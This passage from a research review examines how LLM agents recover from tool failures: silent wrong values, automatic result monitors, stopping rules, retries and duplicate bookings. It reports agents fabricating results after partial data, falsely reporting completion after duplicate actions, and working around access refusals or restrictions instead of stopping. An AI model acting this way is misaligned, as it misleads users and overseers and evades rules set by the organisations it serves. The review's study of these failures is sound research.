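Here $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number of invalid attempts with the old call. A model that abandons the old call after one failure scores 1, and one that tries it twice scores 0.37. Runs that never adapt presumably count as zero, although the formula doesn't cover them. After an error message, the untrained model averaged 0.57. The RL model peaked at 0.49 and ended at 0.37, while the SFT model ended at 0.08.

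Lv and colleagues attribute the decline to the model fitting more and more closely to conditions in which the planned tool works. Trying another tool has no added benefit under those conditions, so the model does it less. They saw similar patterns after retraining with a live mapping service in place of one tool.

The two research groups therefore agree on the order of the three starting points. An untrained model kept the largest share of its accuracy after an error, RL on ordinary tasks lowered that share, and SFT on ordinary transcripts lowered it more:

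| | Untrained | RL, ordinary tasks | SFT, ordinary transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 61% | 51% | 3% |
| Lv and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 76% | 74% | 67% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because every task in the first study involved an error and many in the second didn't. The difference between the untrained and RL models in the second row is too small to mean much. PALADIN's tests were less consistent on this point, since training on successful transcripts lowered the recovery rate of only one of the four models.

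### What each kind of practice taught

To repair the SFT model, Lv and colleagues added trouble to its training transcripts, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They used three kinds of altered transcript:

- **Recoverable anomalies.** A tool returns something unexpected, such as advice to use another tool, and the transcript shows a corrected call.
- **Fatal errors.** A tool fails for good, no substitute exists, and the transcript ends with a refusal.
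- **Renamed tools.** The tools work, but their names and descriptions use different words.

Altered transcripts made up 30% of the training data. Lv and colleagues also trained a model on each kind of altered transcript alone, so this is the most informative experiment on transfer between faults. The table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary conditions, in percentage points, for three of the tests. For fatal errors, it gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the model correctly refused.

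| Altered transcripts in training | Familiar tool with a new purpose | Tool names a replacement | Tools needed in reverse order | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Recoverable anomalies | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

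Practice on recoverable anomalies eliminated almost all of the 45-point loss seen when a tool named its replacement, but left refusals at 1.7%, still below the untrained model's 12.2%. Practice on fatal errors raised refusals to 99.2% but recovered only about 9 of the 45 points.

Some skills did carry over. Practice on recoverable anomalies cut the loss from a familiar tool with a new purpose by about 20 points. Both situations require the model to abandon the tool it expected to use. Practice on renamed tools recovered 11 points when a tool named its replacement, slightly more than practice on fatal errors did, although no tool had failed in the renamed-tool transcripts. Similarly, altered tool names and descriptions helped modestly against runtime errors in the 3-billion-parameter model.

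The near-complete repair in the second test isn't good evidence of transfer, because both the training and the test included tools that named a replacement. Lv and colleagues say they generated the training alterations without knowing the specific variations in the test. That may have kept the test's exact names or wording out of training, but not the kind of fault. Results on fatal errors have the same limitation, since those errors also appear in both. The evidence about transfer comes from the other combinations, where the training and the test differ.

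Two problems make those combinations harder to interpret. Lv and colleagues don't report how the repaired models handled a plain error message or an empty result, so it isn't known whether practice with helpful messages prepares a model for unhelpful ones. The losses in the table also don't match their detailed results for the same tests. For a tool that names its replacement, the table gives a loss of 45 points, but the detailed results give an average of about 25. For tools needed in reverse order, the table gives 28 and the detailed results about 43. Lv and colleagues don't explain the difference, so comparisons between rows are safer to use than the individual figures.

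### Similar errors or similar responses?

In both studies, transfer seems to depend more on the response required than on the type of error. The 3-billion-parameter model had never practised on timeouts, but the benchmark required only a correct tool call, which all its training had rewarded. The model trained on recoverable anomalies had plenty of practice with error messages, but in its training transcripts another call always followed. It almost never stopped when a fatal error required it to.

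The same explanation would fit PALADIN's small losses on error types missing from its catalogue. Its training covered retrying, repairing the request, changing tools, and stopping with an honest report of failure, so a new error would often call for a response the agent had already practised. Its look-up may also have supplied the response. If this explanation is right, a training set needs examples of every response an agent may have to make, and adding more error messages with the same remedy will help less. The idea rests on a few experiments with small models, and neither group set out to test it.

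An agent must also learn when to use a response. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a sandbox with eight tools and nine types of fault, in which the type of fault affected how agents failed more than the choice of model did. Agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool refused a request outright, but they invented results in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data. An agent that has learned to report a refused login may therefore still invent the missing data when a tool returns only half of a table.

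## Can agents handle failures that give no error message?

Agents handle silent failures much worse than explicit ones. When a tool returns a wrong value in the expected format, recent models complete about half as many tasks as with the correct value, and they usually don't notice the error. Training on an error catalogue is unlikely to fix this, because the entries start from a visible sign of trouble. Automatic checks on tool results catch many silent failures with few false alarms, but they miss wrong values that look ordinary.

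### What a silent failure looks like

In the GitHub records, about 15% of failures were wrong values in a valid format. Silent failures take several forms, illustrated here with the flight search:

| Silent failure | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty result | The search returns no flights because the server misread the date | Searching a route that certainly has flights |
| Stale value | The search returns last month's fare | A date on the fare, or a second source |
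| Plausible wrong value | The fare is for Bergen, not Oslo | A second source |
| Write that never happened | `book_flight` returns "confirmed", but the airline has no reservation | Looking up the reservation |
| Changed field meaning | `price` used to cover the whole trip and now covers one leg | Comparing it with the total at checkout |

Real tools can fail without an error message even when no one has injected a fault. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools, mostly biological databases, that agents reach through a shared platform called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. One database returned an empty organism field for an entry whose organism appears on its own website. Another capped the number of results, and the agent presented the partial list as complete. The audit targeted suspected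 weak points, so these counts don't show how often the tools fail overall. The agent generally disclosed explicit errors such as refused access, but it often didn't mention that results might be cut off.

### Why error matching cannot start

PALADIN's look-up needs an observed error to match, and a search that returns last month's fare with a status code of 200 produces no error. Running the look-up on every result wouldn't help, because it always returns an entry and would suggest fixes for correct results too. A stricter matching rule wouldn't help either, since a stale fare of €60 looks exactly like a current fare of €60. The agent can detect the mistake only by comparing the fare with something else it knows or can find out.

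Completing a task after a silent failure therefore depends on noticing as well as recovering. Let $d$ be the chance that the agent notices the failure, $r$ the chance that it completes the task after noticing, and $r_0$ the chance that it completes the task anyway. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = d\,r + (1-d)\,r_0.$$

Practice at recovering mainly raises $r$, the chance that an agent recovers from a failure it has noticed. If an agent notices a quarter of silent failures and can't complete the task when it misses one, raising $r$ from 40% to 95% would raise its overall success on tasks with these failures only from 10% to 24%.

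### Noticing, acting and recovering

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan measured these steps separately. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, the benchmark used in the Fission-GRPO experiments. The tasks involved simulated software for travel booking, share trading, messaging and other work. A fifth of the 1,920 runs had no faults. In the rest, a program tried to inject one fault. The tools then worked normally, except that a missing tool stayed missing. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments produced an error message. In the fourth kind of fault, the call succeeded but the program altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

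Kraishan scored four things:

- **Noticing.** A second model read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It didn't know whether there was a fault.
- **Change of action.** The agent's next call used a different tool or different arguments.
- **Final state.** The simulated software ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.
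- **Repeated calls.** The agent called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

| What the tool returned | Noticed | Same final state | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% | not scored |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

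Agents noticed all three explicit faults about equally often, although each calls for a different response. They probably reacted to the error message itself. The 58.8% for wrong values also flatters them, because they reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked. If they would have made the same complaints regardless of the fault, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining cases:

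$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors.

Comparing final states can miss harm from wrong values because it covers only what the agent did to the software. If an agent reads a wrong fare and quotes it to the user without booking anything, the software is unaffected and the run can still count as a recovery. By this measure, wrong values had little apparent effect. Runs with wrong values ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within ordinary variation, since two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time.

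For the same reason, the experiment can't settle how much noticing a fault helps. Runs in which the agent noticed the fault ended in the right state 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the other runs, but this comparison mixes different types of fault. Within each type, noticing was associated with better recovery, though the association weakened when Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models.

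Reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer, had no clear advantage. Kraishan compared a reasoning model with an ordinary instruct model in each of three families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They reached the right final state 2.4 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen3. The judge credited only doubts that the agent expressed, so it may have missed doubts that a model resolved without stating them.

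### Does it help to warn the agent?

Kraishan also added an instruction to the two Claude models' prompt to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference to the share of wrong values they noticed (60.6% without the instruction, 59.6% with it) or to false alarms.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) argued that models trust faulty tools too much. In one test, they gave models a broken calculator. According to Kraishan, the models often accepted its wrong answers, but a short warning helped them spot errors. However, those models only had to accept or reject a single output, while later benchmarks test whether an agent notices a problem in the middle of a task.

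A more detailed warning did help in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools, and its faults are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. The warning prompt told agents to check that fields were present, values were reasonable and types were right, and to stop and report if no tool could do a necessary step. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with a transient silent failure rose from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve.

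The stronger effect may come from the prompt's detail or from more capable models. ToolMaze's errors are also often easier to spot, since they include physically impossible values and irrelevant replies, whereas a fare that is 30% too low may look normal. Zhu and colleagues report using the detailed prompt only in runs with faults, so they can't show how many false alarms it would cause when tools work.

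Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from far fewer silent failures than explicit ones. The figures for silent failures follow from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 81% | 38% |
| Silent failure | 28% | 18% |

The average gap between failures with and without an error message is 37 points. It is much larger for transient failures, where a simple retry works if the agent detects that it needs one. For permanent failures, agents already did badly even with an error message.

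### The same wrong value for every model

In most benchmarks, agents reach a fault by different routes, so they have different information when it occurs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, avoided this by giving every model the same record of a half-finished task. They built these records from nine e-commerce workflows. At each of 167 points, they prepared three versions of one result: the correct value, a plausible wrong value and an explicit failure. In their opening example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

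The table shows the range across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| | Correct value | Explicit failure | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 72–83% | 51–56% | 28–40% |
| Noticed the problem | not reported | 47–59% | 21–34% |

These rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because the definition is stricter, requiring the agent to both identify the problem and act on it. Agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. An agent can tell that a category such as "blockchain" is wrong only if it considers what else it knows about the user.

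Agents that noticed a wrong value often still failed the task. They completed it in 66% of runs if they called the original tool again and 39% if they didn't. The benchmark always made the correct value available on a repeat of the original call, but agents obtained it in only 87 of the 147 runs in which they called the tool again. Some agents got new evidence and still answered incorrectly. One reconstructed the correct timestamps for a live broadcast, but then redefined the broadcast's opening period and picked the wrong comment.

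Zhang, Lin and colleagues also asked three models to consider whether to verify each result before using it. All three detected more errors and called the original tool more often, but their task success rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. The published comparison covers only wrong values, so the number of unnecessary checks on correct ones is unknown.

Explaining a fault to an agent seems to help much more than giving it extra turns. Tian and colleagues gave agents that had failed a task either a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools or ten more turns without one. The explanation raised overall accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and the extra turns raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, mixes silent failures, such as a change of units, with explicit ones, such as timeouts, so the gain can't be attributed to silent failures alone. A deployed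 agent also gets no such explanation unless another program can detect the fault.

### Checking results automatically

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built such a program in *Outcome Monitors*. It learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive, a status is always one of a few words, or one field can be calculated from another. It then checks each new result against these rules. If a result breaks one, the program passes the result on unchanged, with a note naming the rule and listing other tools the agent could try.

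On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, four models completed 10.9% of the tasks without notes and 28.1% with notes that contained a warning and a list of tools, although the prompt already included an instruction to inspect unexpected results. In a later test, a note without the list of tools did no better than no note, so the agents apparently needed a next step as well as a warning.

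The number of false alarms matters because most tool results are probably correct. If a share $\pi$ of results is silently wrong, and a check flags a share $d$ of wrong results and a share $f$ of correct ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With an invented $\pi$ of 1%, the published detection rates give:

| Who or what does the checking | Wrong results flagged | Correct results flagged | Alarms that are real |
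|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone, in Kraishan's test | 58.8% | 26.8% | 2% |
| Format rules only | 55% | 18% | 3% |
| Rules learned from fault-free runs | 79.6% | 1.39% | 37% |

Kraishan's tasks and faults differ from the others, so the agents' row allows only a rough comparison. Still, at an 18% false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones, while the learned rules produce fewer than two false alarms for each real one.

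The learned rules did less well on faults modelled on published production incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the kinds of rule the program learns. They caught about 46% of these faults, including 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. The notes didn't increase task completion in this test, where about two thirds of runs succeeded without them.

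False alarms can also do harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, the notes came with five extra successes and five extra failures, so the net effect was zero. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that, at their central estimates, the notes do no net harm however few tasks contain a fault. At the pessimistic ends of their margins of error, the notes would help overall only if at least 32% of tasks contained a fault.

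In one comparison, these checks added about 7% to the cost and raised completion by 15 points. Having a second model review each call before it ran added nearly 500% to the cost and raised completion by less than 4 points. That reviewer was adapted from another team's method, so the original might do better, but it would still need the extra model calls.

### Verifiers, second sources and reading back

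Checking outputs against known properties of the right answer can work much better, but a deployed agent can rarely do this. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a control program that diagnoses failures, chooses a remedy and verifies the outcome. In one experiment, simulated tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong outputs. Without a verifier, between 13.2% and 17.6% of outputs were wrong and undetected, depending on the method. Adding the verifier reduced this to zero but increased calls per task from 1.74 to 3.12.

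The zero is weak evidence about live tools, because the verifier used each task's own success criteria, which nearly gave it the answers. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often an ordinary verifier would reject correct results. In a smaller test with a live model and simulated tools, success rose from 29 of 30 runs (96.7%) to 30 of 30 (100%).

Without an answer key, an agent can check a value against another source. In RITE, agents that repeated the original call did better, which gives this approach some support, but RITE guaranteed that the repeated call could return the correct value. If a supplier has changed the meaning of `price`, every repeat will return the same misleading number. The agent then needs an independent source. Two flight-search sites that get their fares from the same supplier may share the same mistake.

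Cross-checks also cause false alarms whenever two correct sources disagree, as they often do on fares, which can change from one minute to the next. None of these experiments measured how often that happens with live services. Even when an alarm is justified, the agent still has to resolve the conflict. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, twelve models reached the right answer in an average of 32% of tasks with conflicting or incomplete sources, compared with 58% when only the format of a result had changed.

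An agent can catch a write that never happened by reading back the record it was supposed to change. For example, after `book_flight` returns "confirmed", it can look up the reservation. This is the most direct check, but it has the least evidence behind it. Kraishan put wrong values only in what the agent read, as did Panthi and Abdelfattah, so the writes still went through. Zhang, Lin and colleagues disabled the steps that would have changed company records.

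A false alarm after a write can also be expensive. A real booking may take a minute to appear, and an agent that finds no reservation may buy a second ticket. For purchases and other irreversible actions, Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend checking that a repeated request can't take effect twice, and possibly asking a person to confirm.

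## When should an agent stop instead of recovering?

Stopping is sometimes the right response to a failed call, but the error message often doesn't show when. A refused login may be a problem the agent can fix or a decision it should respect, and a payment that times out may already have gone through. Researchers' training materials contradict each other on how to handle refused access, and a benchmark built to distinguish retrying, switching and stopping gives no reward for stopping. For payments and bookings, the design of the tool can matter more than the agent's judgement.

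### One refusal, two correct answers

A 401 means the server doesn't accept the caller's credentials, and a 403 means it understood the request but refuses to carry it out. In PALADIN's catalogue, an agent that gets a 403 should report the missing permission and end the task without retrying, because a retry won't change the permissions. Zhou and colleagues instead class 401 and 403 errors as transient, and AgentRobustBench gives no credit for stopping. An agent trained to do well on that benchmark would therefore learn the opposite of PALADIN's rule.

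The transient label doesn't fit this fault very well. The GitHub report the benchmark based it on describes software that left out the authorization header, so every retry would have failed until a developer fixed the software. The benchmark can still reward a retry because it scores only the text of the second call and never sends it to a server.

PALADIN's rule can also be wrong. A live 403 has several possible causes, illustrated here with the flight search:

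| Cause of the 403 | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The access token expired, and the agent may renew it | Renew the token and search again |
| An administrator forgot to give the account access to fares | Report the problem to someone who can fix it |
| The airline doesn't allow automated searches | Stop, and not look for another way in |

Under the general HTTP standard, a client should not automatically repeat a forbidden request with the same credentials. It may try different ones, though the refusal may have nothing to do with credentials. To choose well, the agent has to know what its user has authorised and whether the refusal is deliberate, and the status code doesn't include either fact.

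### Fixing the right answer in advance

A test can avoid this ambiguity if its designers decide beforehand what each episode requires. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for existing benchmarks of customer service and tool use. In ordinary fault injection, chance often determines whether a failure clears. An agent that retries everything looks robust when the failure clears, and a sensible agent can score badly when it persists.

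In a retry episode, every tool the task needs stays available, apart from temporary failures. In a switch episode, the test program blocks one tool throughout but leaves another available that can do the same job. For example, the agent may have to look up a product by name because the look-up by product number is blocked. In a stop episode, the program blocks every route to the answer, and the agent should hand the task to a person.

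Calls to tools that aren't blocked can also fail at random, with a 26% chance of an explicit error and a 14% chance of silently altered data. The program allows at most five random failures per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. A third failure in a row therefore proves that the tool is blocked, but an agent using a live service can never be certain of this. When Chen and colleagues changed the limit on consecutive failures to one or three, the trained system still led the untrained model by about 20 points or more.

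The evaluation covered seven models and ten groups of tasks, without stop episodes. Faults lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. The exception was a gain of six points on only 50 tasks, which is within the noise. Averaged over the ten groups, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost 28 points, while Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B each lost between 13 and 15. Increasing the size beyond 8B therefore didn't help much. GLM-4.7 completed 77.5% of the BFCL tasks without faults and 38.5% with them.

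### A memory of which tools recover

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the 4-billion-parameter model in two ways. One was a tool memory, a block of text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, gives rules for recovery and estimates how often tasks succeed after each error. For each pair of tool and error, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with each episode that succeeded after that error and $\beta$ with each that failed. The prompt tells the agent to retry if the estimate is high, to switch if it is low and the alternative has a better record, and to ask the user or hand over if both are low.

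If a tool appears mostly in hard tasks, its estimate will be low even if every retry succeeds, because the agent fails those tasks for other reasons. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the chance that a retry will work.

The other improvement was reinforcement learning through a curriculum of five phases. Training began with retry episodes only, then added switch episodes, and finally stop episodes, which made up 10% of the fourth phase and 25% of the last. The model had the tool memory in its prompt during training. The table shows the share of 402 held-out retail tasks that it completed:

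| | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Tool memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| RL | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| RL and tool memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, the memory added 16.8 points and RL alone added 6.3. Together they added 20.7, which still left the model 23 points below its score without faults.

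Most of the memory's benefit came from the parts that people wrote, which were the list of alternatives and the rules. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, these raised the completion rate from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. The complete memory reached 37.8%, or 41.6% if it updated its estimates after each episode. Those updates relied on the benchmark's check of whether the task had succeeded, which a deployed agent often won't have.

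The model's RL training carried over weakly to other kinds of work. Without a memory for the new tools, the retail-trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL. Ordinary RL didn't change the completion rate on the full retail set, but that version also lacked the tool memory, so it's unclear how much the order of the curriculum mattered.

### No reward for stopping

A quarter of the episodes in the last phase had no solution, but the agent earned nothing for recognising this. It earned up to one point for completing a task, with deductions for long or repetitive attempts. If it didn't finish, it earned up to 0.3 points for the required actions it had carried out. It could get some of this partial credit in an episode with no solution, but handing over to a person added nothing to its score.

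Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to give up too early. A simplified calculation shows that the risk is real. Let $u$ be the agent's estimate of the chance that a task is impossible, $c$ its chance of completing a solvable task, and $s$ the reward for stopping correctly. If a completed task earns one point and anything else earns zero, stopping pays when

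$$u\,s > (1-u)\,c.$$

With $s=0$, stopping never increases the expected reward. With $s=1$ and $c=0.4$, roughly the success rate of the best version in the table, stopping has the higher expected reward once the agent estimates a 29% chance that the task is impossible. The agent would then abandon many tasks that it could have finished. A smaller reward for stopping, or a penalty for stopping when a route remains, would make this less likely.

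After training included stop episodes, the agent handed over in 33.3% of episodes, up from 23.7%. The increase doesn't show that it handed over the right ones, and the held-out test included no stop episodes. Lv and colleagues found that models reliably refused impossible tasks only after practice on fatal errors, which suggests that knowing when to stop needs direct training. This skill would also matter outside the simulator, since most tool failures that developers report on GitHub are permanent.

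BENCH2ROBUST also includes 401 and 403 errors among the random failures that clear on their own, and its tool memory includes an instruction to retry any failed tool at least once. The untrained model completed 13.5% of tasks with such errors, and the version with RL and the memory completed 36.1%. Some of that improvement probably came from retrying after a refusal, which PALADIN's catalogue forbids after a 403.

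### When a retry buys a second ticket

In BENCH2ROBUST, a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect, so repeating it is always safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. When `book_flight` times out, the agent can't tell whether the request or the airline's confirmation got lost, and if it was the confirmation, a retry buys another ticket.

Some actions are idempotent, which means that repeating them has no further effect. Repeating a request to change a reservation to seat 14C leaves the passenger in 14C, but repeating a ticket purchase can buy a second ticket. A service can make a purchase safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result and doesn't charge again.

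Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate actions. Nine recent models worked with simulated services for billing, email and other jobs, some of which accepted keys. Every task told them to perform each action exactly once, and a hidden record showed what each service had really done. For the strongest models, the result depended on what had happened to the original request:

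| The original request | Would an immediate check reveal the truth? | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the confirmation got lost | Yes | 0.5% |
| Was still on its way | No | 56% |
| Reached the service twice | No | 74% |

The low 0.5% duplicate rate came from agents that checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such episodes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also reports significantly fewer duplicates when a program checks the outcome before any retry. The 74% duplicate rate has a different cause. The network delivered the request twice, so an agent could cause a duplicate without retrying.

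Checking for a reservation before retrying can't prevent a duplicate booking when the first request is still on its way. Li proves this by comparing a situation where the booking request never arrives with one where it arrives an hour later. Until then, the agent sees the same thing in both, a timeout followed by no reservation. If the agent is guaranteed to finish the task within the hour in the first situation, it must book again during that hour. It will then do the same in the second, and the delayed request will produce another ticket. Waiting before the check works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

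An idempotency key removes the dilemma, because the service carries out only one request when the late request and the retry share a key. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Automatic retries by the software around the agent, however, cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

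How a tool describes its keys can matter too. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key alongside an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the tool described the extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so this weakness may disappear in stronger models.

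Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. In 90% of the episodes where Li found one, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A benchmark that checks only whether a booking exists would also count those episodes as successes.

### Avoiding duplicates is not the same as recovering

Preventing every duplicate action can still leave the user without an answer. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's actions. The full version logs each action before sending it and attaches an identifier that lets the receiving system reject repeats. After a failure, it queries the receiving system to find out what happened, which is called reconciliation. Xu compared this version with simpler ones that lack these protections and with one that lacks only reconciliation.

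When the software crashed just after an action or received the same request again, the simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials and the full version in none. A later experiment delayed or dropped the response after the action had taken effect. The table gives its results on Linux:

| Version | Repeated the action | Left the outcome uncertain | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
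| Simpler versions, each | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The middle row shows that avoiding a duplicate is different from recovering. If the software in that row had booked the flight, the traveller would never have paid twice, but the software couldn't have determined whether a ticket existed. The zeros for success in the top row are less informative, because Xu built the simpler versions without any means of recovery.

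The simpler versions repeated only 66 of the 100 actions because one of the three operations, which changed a case's status, first checked that the case still had its old status. After the original request had gone through, that check failed, so the receiving system rejected the repeat. An airline could protect a seat in a similar way by selling it only if it is still free.

With these protections, the full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as finished only if it had a stored record of it, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

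The experiment covers one piece of software and a small database that the researcher controlled, with inputs from only 24 cases. The models had produced their tool calls beforehand and made no decisions after the faults. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between duplicates and recovery, but it doesn't show how well a model would handle the uncertainty or how often live services lose a response.

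### Restrictions that look like faults

Switching tools is good recovery after an outage, but after a refusal it may get around a rule. One of the alternative tools in BENCH2ROBUST identifies a customer by order number when the usual identity look-up is blocked. Using it is the intended recovery, because the blockage simulates a broken tool. If a real shop had blocked the look-up because it suspected fraud, the same calls would bypass its security.

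Agents sometimes treat restrictions as obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. These cases had minimal real-world impact, and they are not evidence that recovery training causes such behaviour.

When an action would break a rule the organisation already knows, software can stop it without relying on the model's judgement. When Xu supplied invalid or outdated authorisation, versions that checked it before sending blocked all 100 actions, while the version without the check carried out all 100. The simplest version with the check ran about as fast as the one without it. But the check can enforce only limits that someone has entered in advance. If an outside service returns an unexplained 403, the agent or its user still has to find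 out what it means.

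## Do the findings hold when real services replace the simulator?

Only one study, *ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed figures for agents that practised recovery on simulated errors and then used real APIs. The practice helped in its tests, but the test sets were small, the models are now old, and most of the errors came from the agent's own bad calls. No study published by early December 2026 appears to report how often a recovery-trained agent recovers when the live service itself fails.

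### Which studies used real responses?

Two other projects trained agents in artificial environments and tested them on real MCP servers. These are *Agent World Model* (2026) and *Rufus-Air* (2026), and both concern general skill with tools, not recovery. The table sorts the training studies by where the tools' responses came from:

| | Tested on simulated responses | Tested on real responses |
|---|---|---|
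| **Trained on simulated responses** | Vuddanti and colleagues (PALADIN); Zhang and colleagues (Fission-GRPO); Zhou and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Lv and colleagues (sandbox) | Polyakov and colleagues; Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (no live recovery rates); *Agent World Model* and *Rufus-Air* (general tool use) |
| **Trained on real responses** | PALADIN's comparison agents, trained on ToolBench transcripts | Lv and colleagues (one tool of twelve, failures injected); Polyakov and colleagues (one further test) |

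Simulated training with real testing (top right) is the combination that can show whether recovery carries over. Most of the evidence is in the top left, including the work of Zhou and colleagues, even though they call the benchmark "sim-to-real" in their paper's title.

Some tests fall between the two columns because they use real tools but inject the failures, so the experimenters still choose what goes wrong and how long it lasts. Iannillo and colleagues did this with MCP servers, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* does it with operating-system calls.

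### Learning from the model's own failed calls

ToolReflection builds its training data from mistakes the model actually makes:

1. A model that has already learned to use tools attempts a set of requests.
2. When a call fails, the program keeps the call and the error message.
3. It adds the correct call, which the dataset supplies, and a short passage in which the model recognises the mistake.
4. The model trains on these corrections by supervised fine-tuning, either mixed with ordinary examples from the start or in a separate round afterwards.

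One test used ToolAlpaca, a dataset with one set of tasks in which ChatGPT imitates the tools and another in which the agent calls real APIs. The training errors were all mistakes that a format checker could catch, such as a wrong tool name or an argument of the wrong type. Polyakov and colleagues rewrote the checker's messages to look like HTTP errors, and report that the model needed this step to cope with similar messages from real tools.

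The model was Vicuna-7B. The table shows how many tasks it completed when the corrections were mixed in from the start:

| Training | Simulated tools (100 tasks) | Real APIs (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 42.0% | 35.1% |
| With corrections from one part of the data | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| With corrections from all of the data | 49.0% | 45.6% |

The abstract reports improvements of 14% with simulated tools and 10.5% with real APIs. Both figures are in percentage points, and the relative gains are about 33% and 30%. But the two figures come from different models. The first model gained 14 points with simulated tools and 8.8 with real APIs, while the second gained 7 and 10.5. Polyakov and colleagues suspect that the first model had partly learned patterns specific to the simulated test.

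The 10.5-point gain on the real APIs amounts to 12 more tasks, 52 instead of 40. If the two models' results were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 points, wide enough to include no gain. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the true margin is probably narrower, but calculating it would require the results for each task. The two versions trained on corrections in a separate round also improved on the real APIs, by 5.3 and 7.9 points, which is somewhat reassuring.

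### Which errors did the agent meet?

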